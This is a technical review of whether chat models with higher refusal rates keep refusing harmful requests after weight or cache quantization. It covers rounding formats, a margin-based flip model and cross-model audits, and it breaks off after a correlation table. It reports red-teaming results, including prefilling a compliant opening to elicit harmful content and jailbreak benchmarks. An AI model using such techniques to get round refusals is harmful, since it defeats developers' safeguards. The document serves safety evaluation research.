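# Does a higher refusal rate predict that a language model keeps refusing after weight quantization?

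## What the hypothesis says, and what quantization does to a model

A large language model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. Developers usually release chat models with 16 bits per weight. At that precision, Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion weights, takes up 14.96 gibibytes, more memory than many laptops can spare. Weight quantization shrinks the file by rounding nearly every weight to one of a few values, often sixteen, and storing the choice in fewer bits. The same model takes up 4.58 gibibytes in the common 4-bit format Q4_K_M, according to llama.cpp's *quantize*, the manual for a widely used quantization program.

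Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud, and they usually test refusal on the 16-bit original. Often a third party makes the quantized copy that runs on a phone or a laptop, using a single command. Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that people usually check only capability afterwards.

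The hypothesis is that models which refuse more harmful requests at full precision lose less of that refusal under quantization. The intuition is that rounding the weights disturbs a model slightly, and a slight disturbance should upset a weak tendency to refuse before a strong one. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) gives a recent version of the idea, a rule of thumb that ordinary 4-bit and 8-bit quantization can be reasonable for "strongly aligned models". If the hypothesis holds, a developer could use a single safety test at full precision to decide which models can be released in quantized form without being tested again.

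### Rounding a group of weights

Quantization programs work on small groups of weights, typically 32, 64 or 128 at a time. In the simplest method, the program finds the largest absolute value in the group and uses it to compute a step size, called the scale. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) divides that value by 2^(N−1) for N bits, so by 8 for 4 bits. The program then divides every weight in the group by the scale, rounds the result to the nearest whole number between −8 and 7, and stores that number. To run the model, the software multiplies the stored number by the scale.

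Take a group of eight weights whose largest member is −0.56. The scale is 0.56 ÷ 8 = 0.07.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.07 | Stored value | Restored weight | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.56 | −8.00 | −8 | −0.56 | 0.00 |
| 0.44 | 6.29 | 6 | 0.42 | −0.02 |
| 0.31 | 4.43 | 4 | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| −0.20 | −2.86 | −3 | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| 0.12 | 1.71 | 2 | 0.14 | +0.02 |
| −0.05 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
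| 0.03 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

No weight has moved by more than half a step, 0.035, but the two smallest have become zero. The largest weight sets the step for all the others. If it had been −1.12, the step would have doubled to 0.14 and the −0.05 would have become zero too. Smaller groups usually give better copies because an outlying weight increases the step for fewer others.

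Smaller groups also take more storage, because each needs its own scale. The eight weights above take 32 bits, and a 16-bit scale brings the total to 48, or 6 bits per weight. If 32 weights share the scale, the average falls to 4.5 bits. Giving each value one more bit roughly halves the step, which cuts the variance of the error to about a quarter. This follows from the standard approximation, which Kurt (2026) gives in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, that the variance is the step squared divided by 12.

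### How the common formats choose the stored values

Round-to-nearest is the method shown in the table, with no further steps. It uses only the weights and counts an error of 0.02 the same in every weight. Some versions store an offset with the scale, so the sixteen values need not be centred on zero.

AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) also takes account of the inputs that the weights multiply. It runs a small sample of text through the model to find which input channels carry large numbers. Before rounding, it multiplies the weights on those channels by some factor and divides the inputs by the same factor. The product is unchanged, but the effect of the rounding error on those weights shrinks by that factor, provided that the group's rounding step stays the same. Lin and colleagues tried this on OPT-6.7B, an older model, with 3-bit weights. Plain rounding raised its perplexity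 (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 10.86 to 23.54, and doubling the weights on one percent of the channels before rounding reduced it to 11.92. A factor of four gave a slightly worse result, 12.36, because the enlarged weights began to increase the step for other weights in their group.

GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds a layer's weights one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts all the remaining columns to cancel the error that rounding introduced in the layer's output on sample text. Because the method minimizes error in the output rather than in individual weights, a restored weight can end up further from its original value than plain rounding would have left it.

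GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, supports a range of quantization schemes. Q8_0 rounds weights to 8 bits in blocks of 32 and averages 8.50 bits per weight. Q4_K_M uses super-blocks of 256 weights, each split into smaller groups. According to Modular's *block_Q4_K*, each group has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum, and the super-block has a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit minimum used to restore them. This layout takes 4.5 bits per weight, the figure Kurt also lists for Q4_K_M. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the measured average in llama.cpp is 4.89, because by default some parts of the model are stored in a more precise type. Q2_K uses a similar design with 2-bit values, which allow only four levels, and its scales, minimums and more precise parts raise its average to 3.16 bits. Qwen's *llama.cpp*, a guide for users of the Qwen models, explains that a good mixture of types greatly reduces the error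 for a slight increase in size.

Bits per weight measures storage, and two builds of equal size can have quite different errors. Kaya made several builds of the same small models with mlx-lm, quantization software that offers round-to-nearest, AWQ and GPTQ in an identical format of 4.50 bits per weight. Kaya then measured how much less probability each build assigned to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. For Qwen2.5-3B, the drop was 0.144 nats per token (a nat is a logarithmic unit of probability) with plain rounding and 0.080 with AWQ. The GPTQ build failed, with a drop of 9.335, and Kaya left it out. The choice of method can also affect test scores. Lee, Park and colleagues, in *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, tested Llama-3.2-1B on school mathematics. The 16-bit model scored 33.4 percent, a 4-bit AWQ build 18.0 percent and a 4-bit GPTQ build 8.0 percent.

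### How developers train refusal, and how researchers measure it

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a model continues whatever text it is given and does not consistently refuse requests. Developers train it to refuse in up to three ways. In supervised training, they write or collect harmful requests, pair them with refusals, and adjust the weights to make those refusals more probable. In preference optimization, they pair a refusal with a compliant reply to the same request and adjust the weights to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, a grader (often another model) scores them, and developers adjust the weights to favour replies that score well. Most developers combine these methods and include harmless requests so that the model does not learn to refuse those too, which is called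 over-refusal.

All three methods adjust the same weights that produce everything else the model writes, so there is no separate set of refusal weights that a quantization program could leave unchanged.

Researchers cannot directly measure alignment strength, which is how firm this training is. Most studies use the baseline refusal rate instead. They send the 16-bit model a set of harmful prompts and count the refusals. AdvBench, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are well-known sets of harmful requests, while WildJailbreak adds the tricks people use to get around refusals. XSTest includes 250 safe prompts to detect over-refusal.

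A model's baseline refusal rate depends on the set of prompts used to measure it, so a ranking of models on one set may not hold on another. At 16 bits, Kaya's Qwen2.5-3B almost never complied with ordinary harmful requests. When Kaya prefilled the reply, writing the first eight tokens (words or pieces of words) of a compliant answer, the model went on to produce harmful content for 18 percent of the same requests. Llama-3.2-3B, with no prefilling, fulfilled 45 percent of a set of jailbreak prompts.

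Researchers then have to decide which replies are refusals. A keyword detector looks for set phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It takes little compute, but it misses refusals in unusual words and counts replies that apologize and then comply as refusals. It does not work with prefilling, as Kaya notes, because the prefilled words occupy the part of the reply that the detector reads. The alternative is a judge, a language model that reads the reply and labels it. Kadadekar (2026) used both methods in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* and flagged any build for which the two refusal rates differed by 20 points or more.

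Judges also make errors. When Kadadekar had a second, stronger model relabel 11,470 items, its labels matched the first model's on 89.9 percent of them. This suggests the labels are consistent, though both models could be making the same mistakes. Kaya labeled replies from three models by hand, without knowing which build had written each reply, and a judge's labels matched on 78, 81 and 90 percent of them. The disagreements were mostly in one direction. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge labeled 21.1 percent of replies harmful, while Kaya labeled 38.3 percent harmful. Much of the gap came from replies that the 128-token limit cut off just as they were beginning to comply.

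Many studies instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. This is roughly one minus the refusal rate, but a model badly damaged by quantization may answer with gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. Gibberish lowers both rates, so the model would look worse on refusal rate but safer on attack success rate.

### Flips and net shift

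Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful prompts. After quantization, it complies with 10 that it used to refuse and refuses 10 that it used to answer. Its refusal rate is still 80 percent, a net shift of zero, although 20 prompts have flipped. If instead 15 prompts flip to compliance and 5 to refusal, there are again 20 flips, but the rate falls to 70 percent.

The first pattern is common in practice. Under prefilling, Kaya's 8-bit builds changed the judge's label on 9.6, 10.1 and 3.0 percent of prompts in three models, but the net shifts in harmful replies were +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, none distinguishable from zero. In both models for which Kaya reports the check, 100 replies regenerated from the same 16-bit weights were identical, token for token, so random variation between runs did not cause the label changes. Kaya's explanation is that many of these replies are close to the boundary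 between refusing and complying. The model always takes the most probable next token, so a tiny change in the weights can alter an early word and, through it, the rest of the reply. Counting only changed labels would therefore suggest that 8-bit rounding did damage, even though the rate of harmful replies showed no detectable change.

"Losing less" can refer to percentage points or to the share of the original refusals that a model retains. A model that falls from 95 refusals in 100 to 85 loses 10 points and retains 89 percent of its refusals. One that falls from 20 to 12 loses only 8 points but retains just 60 percent. Retained share is closer to what the hypothesis means, since it concerns how much of its refusal a model keeps, but this measure becomes erratic when the baseline is low. A model that starts with 5 refusals and loses 2 has lost 40 percent of them. The baseline also affects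 how much flips in opposite directions can cancel out. A model that refuses 98 prompts in 100 has only two left that could flip towards refusal, so nearly every flip is a loss.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Writers on this subject move easily between three statements:

- (a) Within one model, the refusals it holds most weakly break first.
- (b) Across models, those with higher baseline refusal rates lose less of their refusal.
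- (c) Strengthening one model's safety training makes its refusals survive quantization better.

The hypothesis itself is (b), and evidence for either of the other claims does not establish it. One model might refuse 98 prompts in 100, nearly all by a narrow refusal margin (the amount by which its scores favour refusing over complying), while a second refuses only 70, all by a wide margin. The same disturbance might remove thirty of the first model's refusals and none of the second's. Claim (a) would then be true of both models, but (b) would be false of the pair. This is possible because the baseline rate counts refusals without measuring their margins.

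The same format also disturbs different models by different amounts. In Kaya's measurements, plain 4-bit rounding degraded Qwen2.5-3B by 0.144 nats per token, nearly four times as much as Llama-3.2-3B, at 0.038. A comparison across models therefore mixes how firmly each model refuses with how much quantization disturbs it.

Claim (c) is causal, so a fair test of it needs one model with two strengths of safety training. Claim (b) could be true even if (c) is false. If larger models both refused more and tolerated rounding better, a comparison across models would show the predicted pattern, even if extra safety training didn't help any of them. Claim (c) could also be true without (b), because more training might help every model while differences between model families hide the effect in any comparison.

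Only (b) would justify skipping a test, because a developer with a full-precision safety score has the refusal rate of a finished model and no version with weaker training to compare it with. Skipping tests would save work, since one model can be quantized into many builds; Kurt compared thirteen llama.cpp formats for Llama-3.1-8B alone. Ordinary quality checks cannot replace the refusal test. Kadadekar found nine builds whose text quality held steady or improved while their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points. A rule based on the baseline refusal rate would have to catch builds like those. Its serious mistakes would be models that start with a high rate and lose much of it, because the rule would exempt them from the test that could have found the loss.

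## Why weakly held refusals should break first, and tests within single models

Simple algebra about how rounding changes a model's scores leads to claim (a), that a model's weakest refusals break first. The same algebra shows why claim (b), about differences between models, doesn't follow. The reasoning began outside research on refusal. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) credits Dutta and colleagues (2024) with an earlier, similar use of margins to explain why compressed models change individual answers.

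### The chance that one refusal flips

At every step, a language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose a reply will open with either "Sorry" or "Sure", and the 16-bit model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.88 and "Sure" 0.12. The refusal margin, m, is the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure", which is ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12), or about 2. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model refuses whenever m is above zero.

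Quantization changes both scores, so the margin becomes m + ε, where ε is the effect of the rounding error on this particular prompt. The refusal flips if m + ε falls below zero. Across many prompts, ε can be treated as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which gives

chance of a flip = Φ(−(m + μ)/σ)

Here μ is the average push that rounding gives the margin. A negative μ pushes towards compliance. The spread, σ, describes how much the push varies around that average. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With μ at zero, only the ratio of m to σ matters:

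| Margin, in units of σ | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% |

A refusal with a margin of half a unit is more than 200 times as likely to flip as one with a margin of three units. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) derives the same formula for refusal when the rounding affects the intermediate results a model stores while reading and writing, rather than its weights. The derivation requires only a margin and a roughly bell-shaped disturbance.

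### Why the spread grows as bits fall

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) relates σ to the number of bits, starting from the variance of one weight's rounding error, δ²/12, where δ is the rounding step.

Ferrara then works out how far these errors move the margin. For small changes, the effect of one weight is its rounding error multiplied by g, the rate at which the margin changes as that weight changes. Adding up the effects of all the weights gives ε. If the errors are independent and average zero, most of them cancel, and the variance of the total is

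σ² = (δ²/12) × (the sum of g² over all the weights)

Removing one bit doubles δ and therefore σ. Going from 8 bits to 4 multiplies σ by 16, so a refusal with a margin of 8σ in the 8-bit build has a margin of 0.5σ in the 4-bit build. Its chance of flipping rises from almost zero to 31 percent. Ferrara also solves the formula for the fewest bits that keep the chance of a flip below a chosen level. Halving the margin raises that minimum by one bit.

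Several of these assumptions are doubtful. The zero average is only assumed, and it matters a good deal, as shown below. Multiplying each error by a fixed rate is an approximation for small changes, so it is least reliable at 2 or 3 bits. Independence is also doubtful for GPTQ, which makes later adjustments to cancel earlier errors.

σ also varies between prompts, because the rates g depend on the prompt. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 3-bit and 4-bit methods do disproportionate damage on certain inputs, and that different methods tend to do badly on the same ones. Two refusals with equal margins can therefore have different chances of breaking after quantization.

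### Why a high refusal rate can go with weak refusals

A model that refuses fewer harmful prompts than another before quantization can refuse more of them afterwards. Suppose two models both have μ = 0 and σ = 1, leaving aside flips towards refusal for now. Model A refuses 95 percent of harmful prompts, always with a margin of 0.5. About 31 percent of its refusals flip, so its refusal rate falls to about 66 percent. Model B refuses only 70 percent, always with a margin of 3. It loses about one refusal in 740, so its refusal rate stays near 70 percent.

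As claim (a) predicts, the weak refusals broke and the strong ones held, but the baseline rates pointed to the wrong model.

Real models have a range of margins, which arguably restores the link between baseline rate and robustness. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) makes this case for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. It argues that a model with many decisions close to the boundary will get some of them wrong even at full precision, so its ordinary failure rate indicates how many more are at risk. Consistent with this, the quantized agents in its tests mostly made mistakes that the originals already made occasionally, such as calling particular tools that did not exist, and only 0.18 percent of the failures were new. However, the paper treats a high baseline failure rate as necessary but not sufficient for large damage, because the number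 of near-boundary decisions varies between cases with similar rates.

For refusal, there is a further difficulty even if the argument is granted in full. Suppose the margins of two models follow bell curves of the same width, with standard deviation 1, and differ only in where they are centred. Rounding adds an error with μ = 0 and σ = 1 to both, and flips in both directions now count. The formula then gives these results:

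| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline refusal rate | 95% | 70% |
| Prompts per 100 that flip to compliance | 9.0 | 14.2 |
| Share of original refusals that flip | 9.5% | 20% |
| Prompts per 100 that flip to refusal | 1.8 | 8.7 |
| Refusal rate after quantization | 87.8% | 64.5% |
| Retained share | 92.4% | 92.1% |

Model D loses its individual refusals at twice the rate of Model C, as the hypothesis predicts. But it also gains more new ones, because more of its compliant answers were close to the boundary, so the retained shares are almost equal. A study that reported only refusal rates would find no advantage for Model C, even though this example assumes the conditions most favourable to the hypothesis, with margins spread equally widely in both models and an equal disturbance.

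### What changes when the error has a direction

So far the rounding error has pushed as often towards refusal as towards compliance. A nonzero μ pushes every margin the same way. These are the refusal rates of Models A and B after quantization, again with σ = 1 and without flips towards refusal:

| Average push, μ | Model A (95% before, margins 0.5) | Model B (70% before, margins 3) |
|---|---|---|
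| −0.5, towards compliance | 47.5% | 69.6% |
| 0 | 65.7% | 69.9% |
| +0.5, towards refusal | 79.9% | 70.0% |

Wide margins protect Model B in every row, but the outcome for Model A depends heavily on μ. If flips towards refusal are also counted, a positive μ can raise the overall refusal rate by moving some compliant answers over the boundary. A model with weak refusals could then refuse more after quantization than before.

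The effect of a directional error also shrinks more slowly as the rounding gets finer. When both kinds of error are small, halving μ halves its effect on the refusal rate, while halving σ cuts its effect to about a quarter, because most flips from an undirected error cancel. So μ can still affect the results even when it is small compared with σ.

Kaya perturbed models by the same amount as 4-bit rounding but in other patterns, and found that rounding's effect on refusal depended on the direction of its particular error. The baseline refusal rate is unrelated to that direction, so a prediction based on it leaves out μ.

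### Whether the weakest refusals do break first

The most direct test, by Razan and Shivam (2026) in *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips under Post-Training Quantization*, examined claim (a) on refusals themselves. They measured refusal margins on the first token of the reply and compared the effects of real 4-bit rounding error with those of directionless random noise added to the weights. According to Kaya's summary, the refusals that broke were those the full-precision model held most weakly.

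The random-noise calculation also predicted too few flips. Within the margin account, this could happen in at least two ways. Real rounding error might push towards compliance on average (a negative μ), or it might disturb the refusal margin more than undirected noise does (a larger σ). In both cases, more refusals break than predicted, but they can still break in the same order.

Measuring the margin at the first token is sensible because refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply, as Qi and colleagues (2025), whose work Kaya cites, found. Some training methods try to extend it further. But the margin covers only the first token. A model may open with a refusal and then comply, and rounding can also change the outcome at any later token.

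### How well the formula fits other decisions

Studies of other kinds of decision have tested the shape of the curve in more detail. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examined LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. It quantized both the weights and the intermediate results to 4 bits and recorded about 100,000 token choices per model on school mathematics problems. When the original margin was below 0.1, 47 percent of choices flipped in LLaDA and 51 percent in Dream, close to the 50 percent the formula gives at a tie. With σ fitted to the data, the bell curve differed from the observed flip rates by an average of 0.1 percentage points in LLaDA and 0.8 in Dream.

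The formula also implies that coarser formats should reach further into a model's confident decisions. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) gives figures for this from two models built to choose between set options, Clef-flash and a larger one with 27 billion weights. For each question, it recorded the probability that the unquantized model gave to its preferred option. Clef-flash put that probability below 0.7 on 16.3 percent of the questions, and those questions held most of its flips:

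| Build of Clef-flash | Share of flips on questions below 0.7 | Highest original confidence among flips |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 100% | 0.663 |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 98% | 0.867 |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 90% | 0.941 |
| NVFP4 (4-bit) | 86% | 0.969 |

Quantization to 4 bits rarely flips a confident decision, but no level of confidence makes a flip impossible. NVFP4 flipped Clef-flash's decision on 11 of the 18,125 questions where the model had been at least 90 percent confident. In the larger model, NVFP4 flipped 28 of 19,233 such decisions and Q4_K_M flipped 4, while the two 8-bit builds flipped none.

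*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested the zero-average version of the formula on six reward models, which score replies for use in training chat models. Each model compared 6,765 pairs of replies, some designed to trick it. In a 4-bit format called NF4, the flip rates for all six models lay close to a single curve after each model's margins were divided by its own σ. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9 and 100 percent of flips occurred at margins below 2σ.

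The formula was less accurate about the total number of flips. For the reward models, it gave a cautious upper estimate, whereas Razan and Shivam's noise calculation predicted too few flips in refusal. This is a serious gap for a developer who wants to know how many refusals a build will lose, because a method can rank prompts correctly by risk and still be far off on the total.

### Shrinking margins

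Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, dispute the picture of random noise. They studied sixteen models and found, by Kaya's account, that quantization shrinks decision margins, and that it affects different kinds of decision to different degrees. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) gives their relation as

m′ ≈ c·m + b

where m′ is the margin after quantization, c is a factor that shrinks the margin if it is below 1, and b is a constant offset.

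Shrinking the margins does not flip any refusals by itself. If c is 0.8 and b is zero, a margin of 2 becomes 1.6 and a margin of 0.1 becomes 0.08, so the model still refuses both prompts. A refusal flips only if there is also an offset or some remaining noise. If c stays at 0.8 and b is −0.4, every refusal with a margin below 0.5 flips and every stronger one survives. The weakest refusals still break first, so claim (a) does not depend on whether Wu and colleagues are right about the mechanism.

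Flip counts cannot show which mechanism is at work either. Adding noise with spread s to the relation above makes the chance of a flip Φ(−(c·m + b)/s), which is the original formula with μ equal to b/c and σ equal to s/c. When there is no offset, cutting all margins by a fifth has the same effect on flips as making the noise 25 percent larger. To tell the two apart, researchers have to compare the margins themselves before and after quantization.

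*Sirius-Tiamat* made that comparison on an encoder, a model that reads a question and picks one of several options in a single pass. It fitted a line to the margins of half of 1,494 synthetic questions and used it to predict flips in the other half. Compression shifted this model's margins downwards and added noise that grew as the number of bits fell, but it did not generally shrink the margins towards zero. Questions with small margins were still more likely to flip. When one flipped and one unflipped question were picked at random, the flipped one had the smaller original margin in 72 to 99 percent of pairs, depending on the compression setting.

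Random rounding error could cause this downward shift without favouring wrong answers, because the study compared the originally preferred option with whichever other option scored best after compression. If noise moves several competitors at random, the best of them will tend to have moved up, which lowers the measured margin on average. A study of refusal margins would have to allow for this effect on both sides, since chat models can open either a refusal or a compliant reply in many ways.

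Shrinkage would also matter for refusals that survive quantization. A model that still refuses a plain request, but by a smaller margin, would be easier to jailbreak by rewriting the request, even though its refusal rate on ordinary harmful prompts could stay the same.

### Uncertain answers about social groups

The largest body of evidence on uncertainty and flips comes from research on social bias. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) compared the answers of ten chat models with those of five quantized versions of each, using 13 sets of questions and 5.1 million responses in all. For the nine sets with fixed answer options, they calculated the probability the model gave to each option and measured its uncertainty by entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly.

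Answers with entropy above 0.66 changed 10 to 20 percent of the time across the question sets, and 21 percent on BBQ, whose questions give too little information to support an answer. Answers with entropy below 0.33 changed less than 2 percent of the time on most sets. Uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

Two of the sets measure something especially close to refusal, because the unbiased response is to decline to choose. On SocialStigmaQA, the models picked an option such as "can't tell" with almost complete certainty, and fewer than 1 percent of these answers flipped. BiasLens-Choices also offers a "cannot answer" option, but quantization changed its overall bias scores significantly in up to 41 percent of cases, more than on any other set. Declining to answer is evidently more robust on some tests than on others.

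The overall scores rose about as often as they fell, and the formula's μ was near zero when averaged over many models and question sets, though it could be far from zero in a particular case. As expected, stronger rounding changed more scores. With 8-bit round-to-nearest, 2 percent of overall bias scores changed significantly, compared with 9 to 13 percent for the four 4-bit methods.

Among the Qwen 2.5 models, which range from half a billion to 14 billion weights, the rate of significant changes neither rose nor fell steadily with size. Models of similar size also differed, with rates of 2 percent for Qwen 2 7B, 7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 9 percent for Ministral 8B. These results weaken the idea that larger models are automatically safer to quantize, at least for bias.

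Hua and colleagues also used preference tuning to make models less certain before quantization, and more answers then flipped. They called this causal evidence in an earlier abstract of the study, titled *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, but later acknowledged that the tuning may have changed other properties of the models. The experiment is a reason to take claim (c) seriously because it shows that training can alter how easily answers flip. However, it weakened preferences about social bias, and a test of (c) has to strengthen refusals.

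### A model whose refusals hardly moved

Ferrara applies the margin argument to a case where refusal barely changed. Qwen3.6-27B refused 97.9 percent of directly harmful requests at 16 bits per weight, 97.8 percent at 5.24 and 98.4 percent at 2.79. A 1.13-bit build refused 97.7 percent, even though its score on a general knowledge test fell from 94.7 to 87.7 percent. That build has a separate low-bit design, so the first three refusal rates are more directly comparable.

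Ferrara argues that safety training directly rewards refusing overtly harmful requests, which gives those refusals wide margins. Developers have not trained models as directly to avoid stereotypes in open-ended answers, so the margins there should be narrow and those answers should get worse first. The data support the claim about refusals better than the claim about stereotypes. When a small Qwen model judged the answers, the rate of stereotyped answers rose from 4.2 percent at about 5 bits to 7.8 percent at about 1 bit. With an independent judge, the rate was far higher, at 23.8 percent, and changed little further below 3 bits, where it was between 26 and 27 percent. Ferrara therefore calls the increase provisional.

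Ferrara infers the wide refusal margins from the stable rate and what is known about training. The result agrees with the hypothesis because a model with a very high baseline kept nearly all its refusals. A second model, Gemma-4-31B, also stayed near 96 percent at both quantized levels tested. But the two models have similarly high baselines, so showing that a higher baseline helps would require comparing them with models that refuse less.

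### Whether entropy can stand in for the margin

Technical Report 146 gives a null result for first-token entropy, which seems to conflict with the strong relation that Hua and colleagues found. The null result counts against the margin account only to the extent that first-token entropy measures how firmly a model refuses.

With only two possible answers, it would. Entropy is highest when both have a probability of one half and falls steadily as either becomes more probable, so entropy and the size of the margin rank the questions identically. Multiple-choice questions with a few options are not far from this case. The first token of a free reply is different, because a model chooses among thousands of tokens and several of them can open a refusal. Consider two invented prompts, and assume for now that "I" always begins a refusal:

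| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "I" | 0.50 | 0 |
| Probability of "Sorry" | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Probability of "Sure" | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Entropy, in nats | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Log-odds of refusing | 4.6 | 0.2 |

The model is almost certain to refuse the first prompt, which has the higher entropy only because the refusal could be worded in many ways. The model is close to complying with the second prompt, so ranking the prompts by entropy would wrongly predict that the first is more likely to flip from refusal to compliance.

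The assumption about "I" is also unreliable. "I can't help with that" and "I can help with that" share a first token, so a model may assign "I" a probability near 1 even when the second word determines whether it refuses. First-token entropy is then close to zero while the refusal is still uncertain.

*Precision on Demand* (2026) found a milder form of the mismatch in a small model solving math problems. Entropy and margin gave overlapping information about which tokens would flip, but they disagreed at steps where two tokens shared most of the probability. Those steps have a tiny margin but only moderate entropy, because entropy is high only when probability is spread over many tokens.

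A null result for first-token entropy is therefore weak evidence against claim (a). Razan and Shivam's result should carry more weight because it uses the margin itself, although their measure, like entropy, covers only the first token. A better measure would compare the total probability of all the common refusal openings with that of the compliant ones, and follow the reply for a few tokens.

Developers could compute such a margin from the full-precision model alone. *Sirius-Tiamat* recommends a similar check for its encoder, counting how many of a sample of real inputs lie near a tie. For chat models, this count would be more relevant than the refusal rate because it would separate Model A from Model B. To turn the count into an expected loss, though, a developer would still need σ and μ for the particular build, and would have to run the quantized model to measure them.

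## Audits that compare model families

The direct way to test claim (b) is to quantize several finished chat models and check whether those that refused most often beforehand show the smallest drop in refusal rate. Most audits cover a broader question, usually whether quantization is safe at all, so readers often have to work out the answer to (b) from the published figures.

### Nine models and one clear failure

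Prasad and Pal provide the strongest support for the hypothesis. They tested nine instruction-tuned models from six families, each at 16 bits, 8 bits (GPTQ) and 4 bits (AWQ). They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, from 0 (no randomness) to 1. This produced about 322,000 replies across 161 configurations. A panel of six judge models labeled the replies.

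In seven of the nine models, the 4-bit build had the same attack success rate as the original or a lower one. Of the two that got worse, only SmolLM3-3B did so clearly, and it was also the least resistant before quantization. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent, so the share of attacks it resisted fell from 81.5 to 64.0 percent, or 79 percent of its original level.

With so many replies, a rise of 17.5 points is unlikely to be sampling error, but it could easily be a coincidence that it occurred in the weakest model. If baselines had no bearing on losses, the largest loss among nine models would still fall on the weakest one time in nine. The seven models that held steady or improved add little evidence, because they had no losses to rank. The result separates one weak model from the others, but it does not show whether a model with 2 percent attack success is safer to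 quantize than one with 10 percent. SmolLM3-3B is also small, which could matter for reasons unrelated to refusal.

This makes the rule of thumb about "strongly aligned" models hard to apply. A model that resists 80% of attacks isn't obviously weak, and a developer whose model resists 90% can't tell whether it counts as strongly aligned.

The temperature results fit the margin account better than they fit the rule. Raising the temperature made the more vulnerable models much less consistent, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. Prasad and Pal's measure of decision instability reached 53.0 percent at a temperature of 1. Quantization and temperature together mostly did less damage than the sum of their separate effects. This would be expected if both mainly disturb the same prompts, those already close to the boundary, but the totals alone can't confirm it.

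### Eleven models with a compressed cache

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* covers more models and gives refusal rates for each, but the researchers rounded the key-value cache to fewer bits and left the weights at 16, so their results bear on weight quantization only by analogy. For each token, every layer of a chat model computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, and the cache stores them for use in processing later tokens. The cache takes up much of the memory in long conversations.

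The study tested eleven models on 320 direct requests from HarmBench and used WildGuard, a model trained for safety labeling, to identify which replies were refusals. The labels seem trustworthy. On 200 replies from the study's tests, WildGuard's labels matched two human readers' final labels 94 percent of the time, and using the human labels instead changed the reported losses by no more than two points.

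The last four columns show what share of a model's original refusals flipped to compliance:

| Model | Baseline refusal rate | Refusal rate at 4 bits | Flipped at 8 bits | At 4 bits | At 3 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 73.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 66.9% | 69.4% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 14.5% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 65.0% | 2.4% | 5.3% | 12.0% | 72.2% |
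| Mistral-Small-24B | 63.4% | 67.8% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 49.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 63.1% | 58.1% | 2.5% | 15.8% | 62.9% | 94.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 62.5% | 18.1% | 3.5% | 85.5% | 66.0% | 86.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 49.7% | 3.0% | 13.3% | 56.6% | 86.7% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 50.6% | 49.7% | 3.7% | 9.9% | 11.7% | 82.7% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 44.1% | 47.2% | 5.0% | 11.3% | 38.3% | 85.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5% | 38.4% | 10.0% | 15.8% | 33.3% | 95.8% |
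| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.4% | 6.1% | 20.2% | 24.6% | 82.5% |

A rank correlation compares the order of the models by baseline with their order by loss. It is +1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if they are exactly reversed and around 0 if they are unrelated. The hypothesis predicts a negative correlation between baseline and share flipped, and a positive one between baseline and retained share. Calculated from the published rates, the correlations are:

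| Cache precision | Baseline and share flipped | Baseline and retained share |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | −0.96 | +0.75 |
| 4 bits | −0.72 | +0.15 |
| 3 bits | −0.39 | +0.28 |
| 2 bits | +0.05 | −0.17 |

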